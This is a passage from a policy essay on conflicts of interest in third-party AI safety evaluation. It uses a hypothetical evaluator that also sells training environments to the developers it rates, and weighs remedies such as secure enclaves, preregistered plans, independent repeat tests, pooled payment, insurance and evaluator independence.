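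Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot in August. AVERI, an auditing research institute led by Miles Brundage, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. Trask and colleagues reported less than 5% additional computing and found that legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles.

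The pilot still required trust in Google. Some of Google's code was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it, and Google's own services verified the enclave's fingerprint. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation. According to MINT's newsletter *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score.

An enclave would stop developers from copying Larkfield's scenarios during a test. It would do nothing about the similar scenarios that A, B and C had already bought, because it doesn't protect the test from the firm that wrote it, only from the developer. An enclave would be more useful to a custodian that had its own test.

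### Plans recorded in advance

Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record a plan before they start testing. The plan would name the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence needed. Evaluators would have to justify any later change and report unplanned findings separately. Larkfield's plan could fix how testers settle unclear cases, which would make it harder to excuse one failure in five for customers only. Anyone with a dated copy of the plan could compare it with the published report.

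The plan should also say how the evaluator will choose the test tasks. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge that kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. That puts those five at a disadvantage against any newer model. But advance plans don't close the other two routes, since Larkfield could follow a plan that uses scenarios its customers had practiced on.

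### Repeat tests by an unrelated evaluator

An unrelated evaluator could rate the same six agents with its own scenarios and grader. Its results would differ from Larkfield's even if Larkfield were scrupulous, because the two tests would not be equally hard. Comparing customers with non-customers avoids this problem.

Suppose the outside evaluator finds a rate of 12% for all six agents. For D, E and F, this is three points above Larkfield's rating, which may only mean that the outside test is harder. For A, B and C, it is 9.6 points above. The extra 6.6 points need another explanation, and the training contracts are the obvious candidate. If both evaluators used 500 risky conversations per agent, chance would rarely produce such a large difference, although three agents in each group is a small sample.

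Baghai and Becker used much the same method on Indian credit ratings, which was possible only because regulators had required the agencies to disclose their consulting clients. Disclosure may therefore be more valuable for letting researchers measure a bias than for warning readers about it.

The outside result should appear next to Larkfield's own. Loewenstein and colleagues report that a second opinion helped people only when they received it together with the conflicted one, both were accurately labeled, and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. Kalkar and colleagues propose a protected fund for repeat tests, so that neither the paying companies nor the original evaluator could block them.

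### Pooled payment

Under Kalkar and colleagues' larger proposal, developers would have to pay into a common fund, and a separately governed administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a documented conflict or lacked a qualification, but could not choose one. Evaluators would earn their fees by completing stages of the work, with no bonus for finding more failures. Brundage has raised a similar idea, and MINT quotes his summary of it: "auditees can pay but not select."

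The levy has precedents. US public companies must pay fees that support the regulator of their auditors, and drug makers have paid for government reviews of their products since 1992. In Gujarat, the combination of paying auditors centrally, assigning them at random and re-checking their work made their reports much more truthful. Kalkar and Chowdhury belong to a company that works in AI evaluation, so they could benefit from such a fund.

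The fund alone would not affect Larkfield's $12 million a year in training sales. But Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid evaluators to sell "remediation or advisory services" to the companies they evaluate. Environments that teach an agent to ask before issuing a refund could count as remediation. If they did, Larkfield could not evaluate A, B or C, and the fund would need enough other evaluators to choose from.

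### Insurers with money at risk

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes mandatory liability insurance as an alternative to verifiers that developers select and pay. Suppose a shop has 100,000 risky conversations a year with A's agent, and each unsafe action costs the shop $20. At the true unsafe-action rate of 10%, the shop loses $200,000 a year. An insurer that relied on Larkfield's 2.4% would expect losses of $48,000 and set the premium too low. After a year of claims, it would probably stop using Larkfield's ratings or pay for its own test.

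Insurance claims correct a rating quickly when losses are small and frequent. They help much less with a disaster that might happen once in 20 years, and an insurer would not bear the full cost of a disaster that exceeded its capital. It is also largely unsettled who is liable when an agent passes an independent evaluation and then causes harm. According to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, this leaves insurers with little basis for covering evaluators' work. Fathom is a nonprofit that promotes the licensed verifiers AI Frontiers criticizes.

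### The case against strict separation

There may not be enough qualified people to staff separate training and certification industries. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of evaluators as small and say it overlaps heavily with frontier developers' staff and contractors. Chowdhury told Fathom that being a purely independent evaluator is "nearly impossible" at present. If specialists had to choose, many would probably choose training, where there is far more demand.

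Mercor found 256 professionals to contribute to one test, so people who know law or banking are not especially scarce. A rule could let them write tasks for both training and certifying firms, and restrict only those who design the tests and decide the results. Test designers are scarcer, and the certificates and training programs that might produce more of them mostly don't exist yet.

Good tests are also expensive, and training sales can pay for them. Foody's example price for legal work is $2,000 per task. At that price, the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents would cost $960,000. That could exceed a small evaluator's entire budget, but Mercor took in more than 600 times as much in half a year. Split among six developers, the cost would be $160,000 each, compared with the $4 million that A pays Larkfield. Developers could therefore afford independent tests, but they mostly don't have to pay for them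 now.

Firms that build environments learn things that help them test agents, as Mercor did when it found a broken tool while preparing a training run. Independent evaluators can get some of this knowledge from vendors that share their solutions, or through access to training runs like the access METR has had at OpenAI. But a vendor has little reason to describe its product's worst faults to someone who may publish them, so strict separation would probably keep some useful knowledge from evaluators.

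Strict rules could also keep new evaluators out, because a young firm that could not sell training would have ratings as its only income. Kalkar and colleagues suggest grants for newcomers and lighter requirements for small firms. But dual-role firms already make entry harder. Mercor and Surge can publish rankings for free because the rankings advertise their training material, and an independent evaluator has to compete with those free rankings.

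The right balance depends partly on what an agent can do. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compared auditing in nine industry cases, including aviation and nuclear cybersecurity. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where the risks were severe and the information was sensitive. For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part in safety-critical tests that need deep access, and that private evaluators do simpler tests under public oversight. The study describes existing practice and did not measure which systems worked best. Even so, it would be reasonable to require strict separation, despite its drawbacks, for agents that could carry out cyberattacks before requiring it for agents that issue refunds.

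### Competence and access

An evaluator that is independent of developers may still lack competence or access. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, argue that an evaluator also needs the ability to run and repeat tests, and the means to continue over time. In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, teams that designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, data, funding and model access had at most partial independence.

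A 2025 international test of AI agents had a similar division of work. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test material into Kiswahili, but Singapore and Britain led the testing. The published record does not show Kenya running any of the models.

If Larkfield split in two, its rating business could be in a similar position. It would have no training customers to please, but it might have to rent its simulated shops and might be able to test only publicly sold versions of agents. It could not find out what A had trained on. If it also lost its best engineers to the training business and its new grader caught only half of A's unsafe actions, it would publish a rating of 5% when the true rate was 10%, even though it had no conflict of interest.
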